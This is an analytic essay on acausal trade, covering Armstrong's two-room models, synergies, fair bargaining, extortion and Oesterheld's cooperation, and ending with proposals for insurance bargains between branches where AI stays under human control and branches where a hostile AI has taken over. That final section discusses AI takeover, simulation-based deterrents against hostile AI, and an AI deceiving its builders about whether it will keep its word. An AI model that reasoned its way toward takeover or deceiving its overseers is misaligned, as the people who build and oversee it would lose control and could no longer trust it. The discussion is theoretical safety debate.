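A smaller network of certain partners shows the effect only if there are synergies, meaning that an agent gives up less utility by helping several others at once than by helping them separately. In the extreme case, a single gift of size *x* raises every partner's utility by *x* and lowers the giver's by only *x*²/2. Armstrong gave no figures for this case, but they are easy to work out. With two partners, each extra unit of the gift adds two units of benefit, so an agent gives until the next unit would lower its own utility by 2. It loses 2 in total, receives 2 from each partner and gains 2 overall. With one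 partner, it gains only ½. Losing one of two partners therefore cuts the gain to a quarter, because the remaining two agents also give each other less. With *n* partners, the gain is *n*²/2.

Uncertainty and synergy lead to a double decrease in different ways. In the two-room case, uncertainty about the partner makes a gift less likely to be repaid, whereas in a network with synergies, each agent that leaves makes every gift less useful.

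### What an agent can make for a stranger

Armstrong's example of an ideal trade shows where synergies might come from. One agent likes staples and another likes green objects, so both make green staples. The first agent needs almost no extra resources to paint its staples green, and the second needs almost none to shape its green objects into staples. Armstrong called such utilities independent. Clippy and Stapley cannot combine their goals this way, because wire that becomes a paperclip cannot also become a staple.

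Two values can each be independent of a third but not of each other. Staples can be green or blue, but an agent that wants green objects competes directly with one that wants blue objects. Armstrong thought there might be whole families of compatible values that agents could serve together.

A value also attracts more trade if many agents share it, since more of them are willing to give something in return. Because of the double decrease, having more such agents can also lead each of them to give more. Simple values also have an advantage, because a stranger has to work out what other agents want before it can help them, and it is more likely to think of a simple value than a complicated one. This matters especially because agents may start from different assumptions about who else exists, and many of them are still likely to consider simple values.

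Trade also depends on how an agent combines what happens in different rooms. If it wants the largest possible total of something, a partner can help by making more of it, but if it cares about the average, making more may lower it. Suppose one room contains ten people with a happiness of 8 each, and a partner creates ten more with a happiness of 6. Total happiness rises from 80 to 140, but the average falls from 8 to 7. Armstrong considered average-based values almost impossible to trade, since it would be best for a single agent to pursue them. A partner could still raise the average by making people who would exist anyway happier, but it could not safely add people without knowing the average everywhere else.

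Treutlein runs into the same difficulty. Many of the model's results rely on "additive separability", meaning that an agent's utility is a sum of contributions from each player, none of which depends on what the others do. Treutlein regrets that this assumption excludes people who care about average happiness across all universes, and anyone who values a good less when more of it exists elsewhere.

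Values with diminishing returns lie between totals and averages. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that values the number of unique, flourishing humans. This agent gains little from a stranger who makes people identical to ones that already exist, and such duplicates become likely when the number of people is very large.

An agent with diminishing returns also responds differently to uncertainty about how many partners it has. If an agent values the total number of units, a 1% chance of having 100 partners is worth the same to it as one certain partner. If it values *x* units at √*x* and each partner makes one unit, the 1% chance is worth only 0.1, against 1 for the certain partner. The effect on trade depends on the kind of diminishing returns. If a goal becomes harder to advance within one room, agents have a reason to trade, because the first units each makes for the other take little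 effort. If the good loses value as more of it exists anywhere, a distant partner can add less.

### The network that needs names

Armstrong's clearest example of a good that cannot be traded acausally is a computer network. An agent wants as many named nodes as possible in a network where every node has the name of every other node. This value is simple, has no upper limit, and doesn't depend on where the nodes are, unlike Bill's desire for a cap on his own head.

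Suppose the agent has built ten nodes, each of which stores the names of the other nine. A stranger in another room wants to help and builds ten more. The stranger's nodes can store one another's names, but neither group has the names of the nodes in the other room. The agent wanted one network of twenty, but there are now two networks of ten, and any more nodes the stranger builds will not join the agent's network either.

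Greater trust would not solve this. Even if the stranger is certain to exist and cooperate, and understands exactly what the agent wants, it still lacks the agent's 10 names, which it needs to put into each of its 10 nodes. The agent likewise lacks the stranger's 10 names. Together they are missing 200 entries, none of which can pass between the rooms.

If a messenger could carry a list of names in each direction, the stranger could sell its nodes to the agent through causal trade, and either side could withhold its list until the other sent one. The messenger would not have to carry any nodes, so an Everett phone, if one could exist, would be enough to join networks in two quantum branches.

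The agents might be able to get around this problem by predicting the names, a possibility Armstrong did not discuss. If two people agreed before a quantum split that one branch would number its nodes from 1 to 10 and the other from 11 to 20, each could enter the other's names without receiving a message. Agents with no shared past might arrive at the same numbering scheme independently, but they would also have to decide who took which numbers and guess how many nodes the other had built. Whether this would satisfy the agent depends on what it means for a node to "know" a name. Storing a correctly inferred name might count, but prediction will not help if the name has to come from the node that bears it.

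The example therefore shows that distance alone does not determine which goods can be traded acausally. An acausal partner can supply something whose value depends only on what exists in its own room, or something that has to match a distant object, if the partner can work out what that object is like. It cannot supply a connection that requires something to pass between the rooms. For instance, a wish for more friendships in the universe could be the basis of an acausal trade, but a wish to befriend the inhabitants of another room could not.

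### Agreeing on a fair deal without talking

In the two-room model, both sides have the same costs and give the same gifts. Real partners would have different resources and goals, and would need to choose terms separately. Armstrong expected a large trade network to include agents whose idea of a fair deal differs from the majority's. Agents willing to accept the widest range of deals would belong to the largest networks, but would probably gain less from each partner than agents with stricter standards. If two standards cannot be reconciled, the network shrinks, and the double decrease may then affect those who remain.

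Treutlein shows that agents with additively separable utilities can't each choose their own terms, because they will generally miss some of the available gains unless they all maximise the single weighted sum that Oesterheld recommends. Oesterheld suggested weights that give every utility function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread. Treutlein objects with a two-player example in which both get 0 without a deal. The equal-variance compromise gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second would do better to stay out.

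Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which never leaves anyone worse off than they would be without a deal. It also does not depend on how each utility function is scaled, so agents can use it without deciding whether one of Clippy's units equals one of Stapley's. Treutlein thinks it could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. There is modest evidence for this, since several simple sets of axioms lead to the Nash solution and economists have written far more about it than about its main rival. But this evidence shows what human economists find natural, and agents in other rooms may have learned a different economics.

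Even agents that agree on an outcome can miss it if more than one combination of actions would produce it. In one of Treutlein's examples, many pairs of actions would give each of two players 1 unit, which is the fair outcome. The first player chooses an action that gives itself 2 and the other −1, which would be fair if the second player did the reverse. The second player instead chooses an action that gives each of them 0.5. The first ends up with 2.5 and the second with −0.5, so the second would have been better off with no deal. Treutlein considers this unlikely in practice, because it requires the players' options to fit together in an unusual way.

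A greater difficulty is that some agents may do better in a smaller group. Treutlein describes three players who each get 3 if nobody cooperates. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two would get 5 each by trading only with each other, so they have a reason to leave the third out. Players who can talk could offer new terms before anyone left, but agents in separate rooms would have to guess which group the others had chosen.

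Armstrong thought agents might belong to several networks, for different reasons. But the double decrease, or threats between networks, might make it almost always better to belong to just one.

### Threats and the negative side

An agent may also use its power over another's values to demand help. In *Extortion and trade negotiations* (2016), Armstrong distinguished extortion from hard bargaining by comparing a threat with the default, which is what would have happened without the threat. A trader who threatens to walk away leaves the other side no worse off than the default, while an extorter threatens something worse. Carrying out the threat would also leave the extorter worse off than the default, so the only reason to make the threat is to get the victim to give in.

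In the 2017 posts, Armstrong applied this to separate rooms by asking whether a value has a "negative side", meaning that someone can reduce it without any causal contact with the agent that holds it. The value of an agent that wants to minimise suffering everywhere has a negative side, because a stranger in another room could create suffering there. Clippy seems safe if the stranger's room would otherwise contain no paperclips, because the worst the stranger can do is make none. The stranger can offer Clippy a poor bargain, but Clippy loses nothing by refusing. Armstrong therefore held that only values with a negative side are open to extortion, though any agent may get a bad deal.

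Two agents' values can also be opposed. An agent that wants blue objects competes for materials with one that wants green objects, but an agent that wants more green is opposed to one that wants less. Armstrong calls two values opposed if each agent would rather have a trading partner pursue nothing than pursue any mixture of the two. This requires at least one of the values to include wanting less of something. Agents with opposed values may still be able to trade with others, but those others may offer them only a promise not to promote the opposing value.

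Whether a value has a negative side may depend on the default, and people often disagree about what the default is. Suppose the stranger's room is an ordinary office with a thousand paperclips in a drawer. Clippy now has something to lose, because the stranger could threaten to melt them down. The stranger might say that it always melts down spare metal, and that keeping the paperclips would be a favour. Armstrong's 2016 post describes a similar dispute about a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures taken of them. This looks like blackmail, but less so if the couple happened to be in the background of another photograph, which the photographer agrees to suppress for a reasonable fee.

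In another example, two people will both die unless they trade food for water. It is unclear whether the default is that both die or, since neither would choose death, that they trade at least enough to survive. Armstrong thought settling on some default mattered more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know it. Social norms and earlier dealings help to settle it in ordinary life, but agents in separate rooms have no such history and cannot tell each other which default they have in mind.

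An extorter in another room also has to rely on prediction, because it can't deliver its threat or see whether the victim has given in. Carrying out the threat would leave it worse off, so it has no reason to threaten a victim that it expects to resist. A victim that reliably refuses could therefore be safer than one that gives in, if the extorter can predict the refusal and has not already committed to punishing it.

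Treutlein suspects that threats matter less in this setting than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes one explicitly, but leaves the question open. Allowing threats can leave a player worse off than if there were no bargaining at all. In one example, two players would each get 3 if they looked after themselves. If each instead prepares the threat that most improves its bargaining position, the Nash solution gives one player 2.5 and the other 4.75.

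An agent can lose in this way even when nobody threatens it. Treutlein gives another example in which three players pursue their own goals and get 5, 5 and 15. The first two could instead cooperate on a goal they share and get 8 each, but the third player's payoff would fall to 5 because it had been benefiting from what they did for their own reasons. This is not extortion, since the first two do not want to harm the third player and are not asking it for anything.

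### Practical obstacles

Armstrong began the series expecting to find subtle theoretical questions but concluded that most of the problems were practical. The only large theoretical questions left were how to treat infinite worlds and whether to accept pre-existence deals. Otherwise, Armstrong thought the situation was not hard to model. The practical problems were finding partners, dividing the gains, avoiding extortion and coping with the double decrease. Potential partners might be too unusual to predict, have incompatible values or ideas of fairness, or have a barrier that stops them from trading.

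Despite these obstacles, Armstrong suggested that a great deal of acausal trade could happen, because the number of potential agents could be "absurdly high". Armstrong thought trade probably needed such numbers to make up for the guesswork. The two-room figures give a rough idea of how many partners an agent would need. If there are *n* possible partners, each with an independent probability *q* of existing, and no synergies, the agent expects to gain *nq*²/2. To gain as much as it would from one certain partner, it needs 1/*q*² possible ones. That is 100 if each has a 10% chance of existing, and a trillion if each has a one-in-a-million chance. If it could first check whether each one exists, it would need only ten in the first case and a million in the second.

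These numbers may be small compared with the size of the universe, but the agent also has to work out what each partner wants. The argument from numbers also fits poorly with the assumption that N is finite. Treutlein notes that if the universe is large enough for this kind of cooperation, it is most likely infinite, a case both models leave out.

It is also doubtful that all the remaining obstacles are practical. Agents could know everything about one another's preferences and still have no factual basis for comparing their gains or choosing a default against which to judge threats. The network is an even harder case, because if a node can learn a name only from the node that bears it, the agent that wants a larger network gains nothing from partners in other rooms, however many there are.

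## Trading with people who can only be imagined or inferred

Armstrong gave the agents in his rooms a probability that each neighbour existed. Real agents would have to work out these probabilities themselves, along with what each neighbour wants and whether it would cooperate.

### Trading in bulk

*Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), a general discussion on LessWrong, contains an early exchange on this problem. Carl Shulman had asked whether controlling all of the reachable universe would be a hundred times better than controlling 1% of it. Wei Dai thought so, partly because whoever controls more has more to offer agents in other possible worlds. Some of those worlds might have far greater resources than ours, and their inhabitants might give up a small share of their world for a large share of this one. But Dai worried about the "combinatorial explosion" of potential partners and asked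 how they would find each other. Even if agents could differ in only 100 yes-or-no respects, there would be about 10³⁰ kinds of agent.

Vladimir Nesov replied that people face the same explosion whenever they plan ahead. They can't pick out the exact sequence of events that leads to a good future, but they can choose actions that make good outcomes more likely "in bulk". Similarly, a trader would not know whom it was trading with, only that its actions were helping on balance. JoshuaZ asked whether the set of futures with a substantial probability wasn't much smaller. Nesov came to agree that the analogy was bad, and no longer thought trade across all possible worlds was probably feasible, though it still seemed possible in theory.

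JoshuaZ's question points to a real difference between trading with other worlds and deciding whether to take an umbrella. Someone deciding about an umbrella can see the sky and knows roughly how weather works, and the umbrella is equally useful on countless slightly different rainy afternoons. A trader has no comparable information about other worlds, and what helps one of their inhabitants may harm another. Trading in bulk therefore works only if agents' wants fall into fairly few groups, or if very different agents would welcome the same thing.

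### An agent nobody expects

Even a good estimate of what most agents want will miss unusual agents, whose position Armstrong considered in a 2017 LessWrong post. A distant trader knows nothing about any particular partner and has at most a statistical picture, based on the early state of the universe, how often life evolves, and perhaps some simulations. An agent of a rare kind can't let distant traders know that it exists, so they have little reason to help it.

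An agent's own existence is evidence that its kind may be less rare than it seemed, but only agents of the same kind have this evidence. Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that one room in a thousand contains an agent of kind K, and a 90% chance that only one in a billion does. An outsider then expects about one K in every 10,000 rooms. An agent of kind K that counts its own presence as evidence becomes almost certain of the higher figure and expects one in every thousand, ten times as many as the outsider expects. Armstrong concluded that agents of the same kind would therefore trade mainly with each other, which helps them only if they want different things.

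Unusual agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagined a group of humans with the same values who give one member control over everything. By coincidence, they choose the one person whose way of making decisions is unrelated to anyone else's. Distant traders have already allowed for what a typical human would do, and this person's decisions don't affect that, so the new dictator can keep whatever the traders provide and give nothing back. A dictator who also has unusual values has even more reason to defect, since gifts meant for ordinary humans would be of little use. The group can't deliberately exploit this by appointing an eccentric, because distant traders could then expect the appointment.

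Armstrong thought it possible that no acausal trade would happen if all agents were unusual enough and their values different enough. Whether this is so depends on how widely agents vary in what they want and whether they will cooperate, because a distant trader needs to know only these two things about its partners. A baker can likewise predict roughly how much bread customers will buy, even though no two of them are alike.

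### Changing places with someone imagined

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who posts as owencb, proposed that an agent can narrow its search of possible worlds to one that comes easily to mind and whose inhabitants would just as easily think of the agent's world.

Suppose that in scenario X, agent A can help agent B. A can easily imagine a scenario Y in which the positions are reversed, so that B′, who is very similar to B, can help A′, who is very similar to A. B′ can imagine X just as easily. For instance, in X a storm has wrecked Bill's boat and Rose has one to lend, while in Y the storm has wrecked Rose's boat and Bill has one to lend.

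| | Scenario X | Scenario Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a boat** | B (Bill) | A′ (Rose's counterpart) |
| **Can lend one** | A (Rose) | B′ (Bill's counterpart) |
| **What the lender gains** | A cares about A′, whom B′ helps | B′ cares about B, whom A helps |

Rose (A) is trading with the Bill who still has a boat (B′). She lends her boat to the Bill in front of her, but he gives her nothing in return.

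Owencb suggested that some moral rules could have arisen this way. If Rose trades with the counterpart who would have her good luck if their positions were reversed, she follows the golden rule and treats Bill as she would like him to treat her. Owencb offered this only as a possible explanation of why people have the rule.

The same idea might explain why people feel more obliged to their neighbours than to strangers. Rose can easily imagine changing places with someone in her own town, and she expects that person's counterpart to imagine it just as easily, so she can be fairly confident the counterpart will help. She and a farmer on another continent would find it harder to imagine being each other. If social changes made it easier for people to picture each other's lives, they should feel obliged to more people. Owencb thought this might be testable but had not worked out a test. More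 speculatively, people who traded with enough counterparts might all come to serve an average of everyone's interests, giving more weight to those with more power and less to those who would not trade.

A reader called gjm asked what it means to reverse two people's positions. A white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States could hardly have been the slave of a man he owned unless both men, and the society around them, had been utterly different. Owencb agreed that people would find such a reversal harder to imagine and would therefore trade less across it, but added that the reversal need not be exact, since the slaveowner could imagine the other man having some different kind of power over him. People may well trade less in such cases, but that is an awkward basis for the golden rule, because they would owe least to those over whom their power was most secure.

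Another reader, Lumifer, made the more basic objection that "counterfactual" means made up, so B′ is a figment of A's imagination, and nobody can trade with a figment. The commenter evand suggested that people do something like this when they help a friend and think "they would have done the same for me". Lumifer answered that the friend is real, and that helping without expecting repayment is altruism, not trade.

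One of Owencb's two replies was that B′ may be a real person. In a large multiverse, people very like Bill and Rose live through many variations of their situation, and being able to picture a variation is some evidence that it exists. A reader called kokotajlod pointed out that this is simply acausal trade with someone in another universe. The traders then use imagination only to find a partner.

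The other reply was that acting as if B′ were real is a useful rule. It is simple enough for people to follow, and they do better if others follow it too, so the trade is really with other people who use the same rule. In an example from the commenter Bobertron, if a storm wrecks Rose's boat next year, the real Bill will probably resemble the Bill she imagined and lend her his boat. Lumifer called this a remarkably convoluted description of helping a member of one's own group. If Bill helps because he remembers the loan, his help is also ordinary reciprocity.

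Both replies answer Lumifer by replacing the imagined partner with a real one. Neither gives Rose a reason to trade with a B′ who exists nowhere, and Armstrong's objection to pre-existence deals applies to such a partner too. kokotajlod doubted that humans could make these trades even with a real B′, because they can't check that a counterpart would keep the bargain, whereas two AIs that could simulate each other might be able to.

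### Cooperation without repayment

Oesterheld's proposal does not require anyone to identify a particular counterpart, because it assumes that a large universe contains many agents who think about these problems in much the same way but want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to everyone with that aim, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. Someone else, who cares mainly about art, lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's choice to help the other's cause is evidence that the other is doing the same.

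Oesterheld argues that agents who reason alike can still have different values, and so may have something to trade, because decision theory is about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. For example, twenty sadists playing for hours in which to torture someone would have the same reason to cooperate with each other as twenty people playing for money.

In acausal trade as usually described, each agent has a model of the other and cooperates only if the other does. This resembles the strategy that won Axelrod's tournament, with predictions in place of past moves. But it can lead to an endless loop, because the first agent has to predict what the second will do, which depends on what the second predicts about the first. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes escape the loop. Oesterheld thinks correlated agents can avoid it altogether, because their similarity already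 links their decisions, and he therefore recommends that humans rely on this similarity to cooperate.

An agent may also have reason to help someone who can never return the favour. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players, each of whom can either give $5 to the next player or take $2. They reason alike, and none of them knows her place in the line. A player who gives can expect that the player before her gave too, so she expects to receive $5 instead of $2. Ordinary reciprocity would not work here even if the game were repeated, because no player can reward or punish the one before her.

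Cooperation can break down if the players learn their places. The first has nobody behind her and so no reason to give. The second can foresee this, so she has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to each player after her. Knowing too much about the other players' choices has a similar effect. In another of Oesterheld's examples, twenty people send in their moves by post, and a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting them tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She then learns almost nothing more about their choices from her own, so she does better by defecting, unless she committed to cooperating before hearing the prediction.

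This is partly why Oesterheld applies the idea to distant civilisations and expects it to matter little between people on Earth, who know a lot about each other and can usually rely on reciprocity. Knowing little about other civilisations makes it harder to tell what they want, but it also means that our own choice can still be evidence about theirs.

As with the two caps, the larger the gain from trade, the less informative the choice has to be. Suppose an agent can give another agent *b* units or keep *s* for itself. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other cooperates if the agent does, and P(C|D) the probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. An EDT agent should cooperate if

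*b* × [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] > *s*

The person who can produce 100 units for others instead of 1 should help as long as the difference in brackets is above 1%.

Oesterheld lists five conditions for an agent to take part. It must care about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or experiences, and this concern must extend to places where other cooperators live. The others must be able to learn what it values and be able to promote it. Finally, everyone must be better off than without cooperation.

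Learning what others value may be the hardest part. Some might argue that nobody will ever know enough about any other value system to spend resources on it. Oesterheld answers that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth disagree about what matters, so no one has much reason to assume that their own values are the most common in the universe. This is a good argument against serving only one's own values, but it leaves open what to serve instead. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape moral values, and making sure that better-informed descendants, including AI systems, take up the question. It would be enough to help many cooperators on balance without knowing who they are, which is close to Nesov's original idea of trading in bulk.

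### When cooperating with strangers pays

Treutlein models this kind of cooperation as a game between players in separate universes. Each player has a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and treats its own type as evidence about the others' types.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player has a reason to choose differently. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard kind for games in which players are uncertain about each other, each player treats the others' choices as independent of its own, so each player in Treutlein's model pursues its own values. Treutlein therefore uses "dependency equilibria", a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The players share a belief about how their choices are related, and each chooses the act with the best expected result, given what that act indicates about the others' choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual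 cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player thinks that defecting would be a sign that the other defects too.

A small example shows why numbers matter. There are two types of player, and any other player is equally likely to be either. A player who cooperates produces 2 units for each type, while a player who defects produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Suppose all players make the same choice and know that they will. Treutlein gives figures that match the first and last rows below, and the middle row follows from the same formulas.

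| Other players | Expected units if all cooperate | Expected units if all defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |

With *n* other players, cooperation gives each player 2 + 2*n* units, and defection gives 3 + 1.5*n*. By cooperating, a player loses 1 unit because it produces less for itself, but gains half a unit on average from each of the others, so cooperation is better when there are more than two other players.

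When there are very many players, what each does for itself hardly matters, and whether cooperation pays depends almost entirely on how likely the others are to have different values. Let *q* be the probability that another player is of the other type. A player of the other type provides 2 more units by cooperating, while a player of the same type provides 1 unit less. So cooperation pays only if 2*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means *q* must be above 1/3. If *q* is lower, adding more players doesn't help.

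Treutlein's general condition has the same form. A type's gains from the others, weighted by how likely it thinks they are to exist, must exceed its losses from its own members' cooperation, weighted by how likely it thinks those members are to exist. If everyone has the same values, there is nothing to gain. Doubting that strangers reason similarly has the same effect as doubting that they exist, and can contribute to a double decrease.

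Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as the Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Many outcomes usually qualify, so the players still need something like the Nash bargaining solution to settle on one. The proof assigns the players the convenient belief that anyone's departure from the chosen outcome is evidence that the others are pursuing only their own values. Cooperation is consistent with that belief, but strangers may have no reason to hold it. Treutlein acknowledges that it is too much to assume shared beliefs without something like repeated contact or mutual simulation to produce them.

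Treutlein also sees no difference in principle between Oesterheld's proposal and acausal trade. When two agents are similar but not identical, each has to estimate what the other will do by considering how the other would reason about its own situation. Oesterheld hoped to avoid this loop, but only exact copies escape it, and they have little reason to trade.

### Universes that specialise

Oesterheld's example depends on one world having plenty of art and another having little suffering left to relieve. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, instead expects most of the gains to come from some universes being better than others at producing certain things. Nesov had already applied comparative advantage to possible worlds in the 2010 thread.

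Suppose people in our universe want widgets, and people in another want diamonds. If each universe used all its resources to make just one of these goods, it could produce the following amounts.

| | Widgets | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| **Our universe** | 100 | 300 |
| **Other universe** | 1,000 | 500 |

The other universe is better at making both. If each universe makes only what its own people want, there will be 100 widgets and 500 diamonds. If ours makes only diamonds and the other puts 30% of its resources into widgets, there will be 300 widgets and 650 diamonds. Both groups gain because our universe gives up a third of a widget for each diamond it makes, while the other gives up two.

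Stein-Perlman expects advanced civilisations to simulate other universes, find out what the cooperative agents there value, and then fill their own universe mostly with whatever it is best suited to make. The exchange need not be between only two universes, since we might make diamonds for one group and receive widgets from another. Wanting something strongly would not always mean having to give a lot for it. If someone elsewhere badly wants a particular QR code to exist in our universe, many people here could make it, so competition would reduce what the makers get in return to the value of the resources they use.

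Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the comparison with a market is imperfect, because the agents might instead all maximise one combined utility function. If that function counted every widget and diamond equally, the other universe would make 1,000 widgets and ours 300 diamonds. The total would be higher, but the people who want diamonds would have fewer than the 500 they could have made for themselves. Treutlein's objection to compromises that leave someone worse off would then apply.

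Stein-Perlman quotes comments by Emery Cooper, who finds it plausible that universes with different physical laws should specialise heavily, but also expects goods that serve several values at once to be important. Many values concern groups of complex minds, so one society could satisfy several of them, much as a green staple satisfies two of Armstrong's agents. Stein-Perlman thinks such compromises matter less than specialisation.

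One reader objected that division of labour on Earth requires moving goods to the people who want them, and that nobody here benefits from something made in another universe. Stein-Perlman agreed that the argument depends on people caring about what exists elsewhere, but expected many do. As with Bill's red cap, the objection applies only to people who want the goods for their own use.

Another reader argued that we can't change what other universes produce. On this view, making diamonds means fewer widgets here and no more anywhere else, so we do best by making widgets. Stein-Perlman replied that, as in Newcomb's problem, we choose the output of our decision procedure, and a good predictor will have anticipated it. This repeats the dispute about playing against a twin, and neither side offered a new argument. The reply also depends on someone in another universe being able to predict us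 well. Stein-Perlman did not defend this assumption, and asked readers to treat the whole argument as conditional on acausal cooperation being workable.

### Predicting agents without a description

The usual answer is that agents could make these predictions by running simulations. Tom Davidson argues in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* that a world like ours would be worth simulating because it is about to become able to make binding deals. The simulation would show who ends up with power, what they value, and whether they want to trade. Even if someone ran it for entertainment, they could sell that information to traders.

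An agent that trades by simulating other worlds has to decide which worlds to simulate, a problem that critics on LessWrong raised in 2025 and 2026. Examples of acausal trade tend to feature two agents who can model each other in detail, as though each already had a description of the other. Agents who have always been separate have only a general theory of what other worlds might contain, and there are far too many possible agents to examine one by one. One critic argued that using a single atom for a femtosecond to model any particular agent would give that agent far more attention than it deserves.

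A trader could then respond only to an average over all possible agents. Suppose some of them would reward us for putting an apple in a certain place. Without more information, we should expect about as many to want it somewhere else, so we have no reason to move it. Counterfactual mugging faced the same difficulty with the being that rewards people for refusing Omega. By this argument, acausal trade works only if values vary enough for agents to want different things, but not so much that their wishes cancel out. The critic estimated that this would require roughly 10 to 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences, and thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the real number fell in that range.

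The argument is strong against trades involving apples, but it treats all preferences as about equally likely. Evolution probably favours some over others, since creatures that don't mind injury or death tend to leave fewer descendants. Oesterheld points out that people with very different values agree that suffering, war and premature death are bad. A trader who prevents these harms has some reason to think many strangers would approve, without modelling any of them. But most people already have reasons to prevent these harms, so the prospect of trade may not change what they do. One of Stein-Perlman's readers suspected that most acausal trades worth endorsing would be hard to tell apart from ethics.

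Defenders of acausal trade answer that nobody needs to trade with every possible agent. A civilisation could look for partners with similar physics and simple, easily satisfied wants, or study the other civilisations within its reach and extrapolate to those beyond it. Narrowing the search helps only if each side's shortlist includes the other, which is the same requirement that owencb placed on imagined scenarios. People also have very little to extrapolate from, since they know of only one planet with a civilisation.

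Even an accurate average would not be enough to make trade worthwhile. Suppose a distant trader correctly estimates that 40% of a million civilisations like ours cooperate, and gives in proportion. If our decision is unrelated to theirs, defecting lowers that figure by only one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and we lose almost nothing. If most of them decide as we do, our defection is evidence that the figure is far lower than 40%. Armstrong's dictator fits the first case and Oesterheld's cooperators fit the second. Nobody can measure which of them we resemble more.

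Both problems are less severe between branches of a single history. Their inhabitants know how things stood before the split and can ask how events might have gone differently from there, which is much easier than guessing what an unknown universe contains. But trade is only worthwhile if the branches have diverged enough for their inhabitants to want different things.

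## Insurance between branches where AI turned out well and badly

If people keep control of AI in one branch of history and lose it in another, the agents in control of the two branches might have very different goals. Several writers have proposed a bargain in which an AI that has taken over spares the humans in its branch, and a civilisation that kept control devotes some of its resources to whatever that AI values. This would be insurance for the humans, who would give up a little in the branches where things go well to avoid losing everything where things go badly. The AI could gain from providing the insurance if it is indifferent to risk, as Annie did when she insured Bob.

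### Nelson's deterrent

Rolf Nelson proposed a forerunner of this bargain in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Under his plan, a friendly AI, if people ever built one, would simulate hostile AIs to see how they behaved. A hostile AI that knew of the plan could not be sure it wasn't in a simulation, so it might treat humans well. Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) compares this with a thought experiment about a villain, Dr. Evil. The defenders of Earth tell him they have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. The philosopher Adam Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson doubted that Elga would really give in.

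Nelson also listed six ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or reason in a way that wrongly ruled them out. Its makers, or an evolutionary process, might have left it with a fixed belief that its world is real. It might respond by making many simulated copies of itself. Finally, its goals might concern only things outside any simulation, or include refusing to be manipulated. Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but that the stakes justified trying it.

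A reader on LessWrong later objected that a hostile AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated the AI would find that it had done this and would have no reason to threaten it. This is a good objection to threats, but an AI has less reason to make itself unable to understand an offer that would leave it better off.

A LessWrong comment from June 2010 turned the deterrent into such an offer by modelling it as a counterfactual mugging. The hostile AI is like the agent that has seen the coin land tails. It gives up a small part of its world, the equivalent of the $100, because a friendly AI would have given up part of its own world if events had gone differently. The commenter concluded that if humanity is going to lose control anyway, leaving behind a hostile AI is much better than leaving none, because a hostile AI can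 trade with the friendly ones that might have existed. The commenter still thought that making a friendly AI more likely was far more important, and later became much less certain of the argument and could not see how anyone could use it.

If the friendly AI exists nowhere, this is a pre-existence deal, and Armstrong's objection applies: the hostile AI would give something up and get nothing back. The many-worlds interpretation makes the bargain more plausible, because some branches may contain a friendly AI that could give something in return.

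### Two ways to pay

A surviving civilisation could fulfil its side of the trade in its own branch, for instance by building paperclips for an AI that wants them. This is the trade between Clippy and Stapley, with a human civilisation in Stapley's place, so the AI must care about paperclips it will never see and reason acausally.

The civilisation could instead run simulations in which an AI has just taken over, and reward the simulated AI if it spares its humans. Sparing them would cause the simulated AI to receive the reward later in its own life. An AI that cannot tell whether it is simulated therefore has a causal reason to spare its humans, just as a CDT agent has a reason to take one box if it might be the predictor's simulation. A real AI would act on the same reasoning, although it would never receive the reward.

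The simulations give the AI a causal reason to cooperate, but they give no such reason to the humans who spend resources running them. By the time those humans run the simulations, they have already kept control of their own branch, and nothing they do can help the people in another. The AI in that other branch spares the humans there only because it expects someone somewhere to run simulations like these.

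### Soares's case against counting on a bargain

In 2022 Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory (FDT), argued that people should not expect such bargains to save them. An AI that follows FDT has no general wish to cooperate. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because that makes it richer, and would take both boxes if their contents didn't depend on its choice. It would spare humans only if doing so brought it more of what it wanted.

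People who had built a dangerous AI but not yet released it could try to bargain with it directly. Suppose they released it because they thought there was a 50% chance that it would later give them half the universe. They would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. To make honesty worthwhile, they would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its word. Soares thought that people who could do this could probably build a friendly AI instead.

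Soares did not think simulations would help either. An AI could notice that the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people can build now. People might promise to run better simulations later, using the half of the universe that the AI had given them. But if they then rewarded it with 1% of the universe, it would have 51%, when it could have kept everything. It was also unclear why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than the building of gold obelisks. Soares suggested that people could instead hope that kind aliens would one day meet the AI at the edge of its territory and buy its stored records of human minds.

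### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepted most of these points but argued that they did not affect the strongest proposal. In that proposal, the offer would come from a civilisation that had aligned its AI with its own aims and then settled much of the universe. Its simulations would be far better than any that people could build today. It would offer ten planets in return for one, without drawing on anything the hostile AI had given it.

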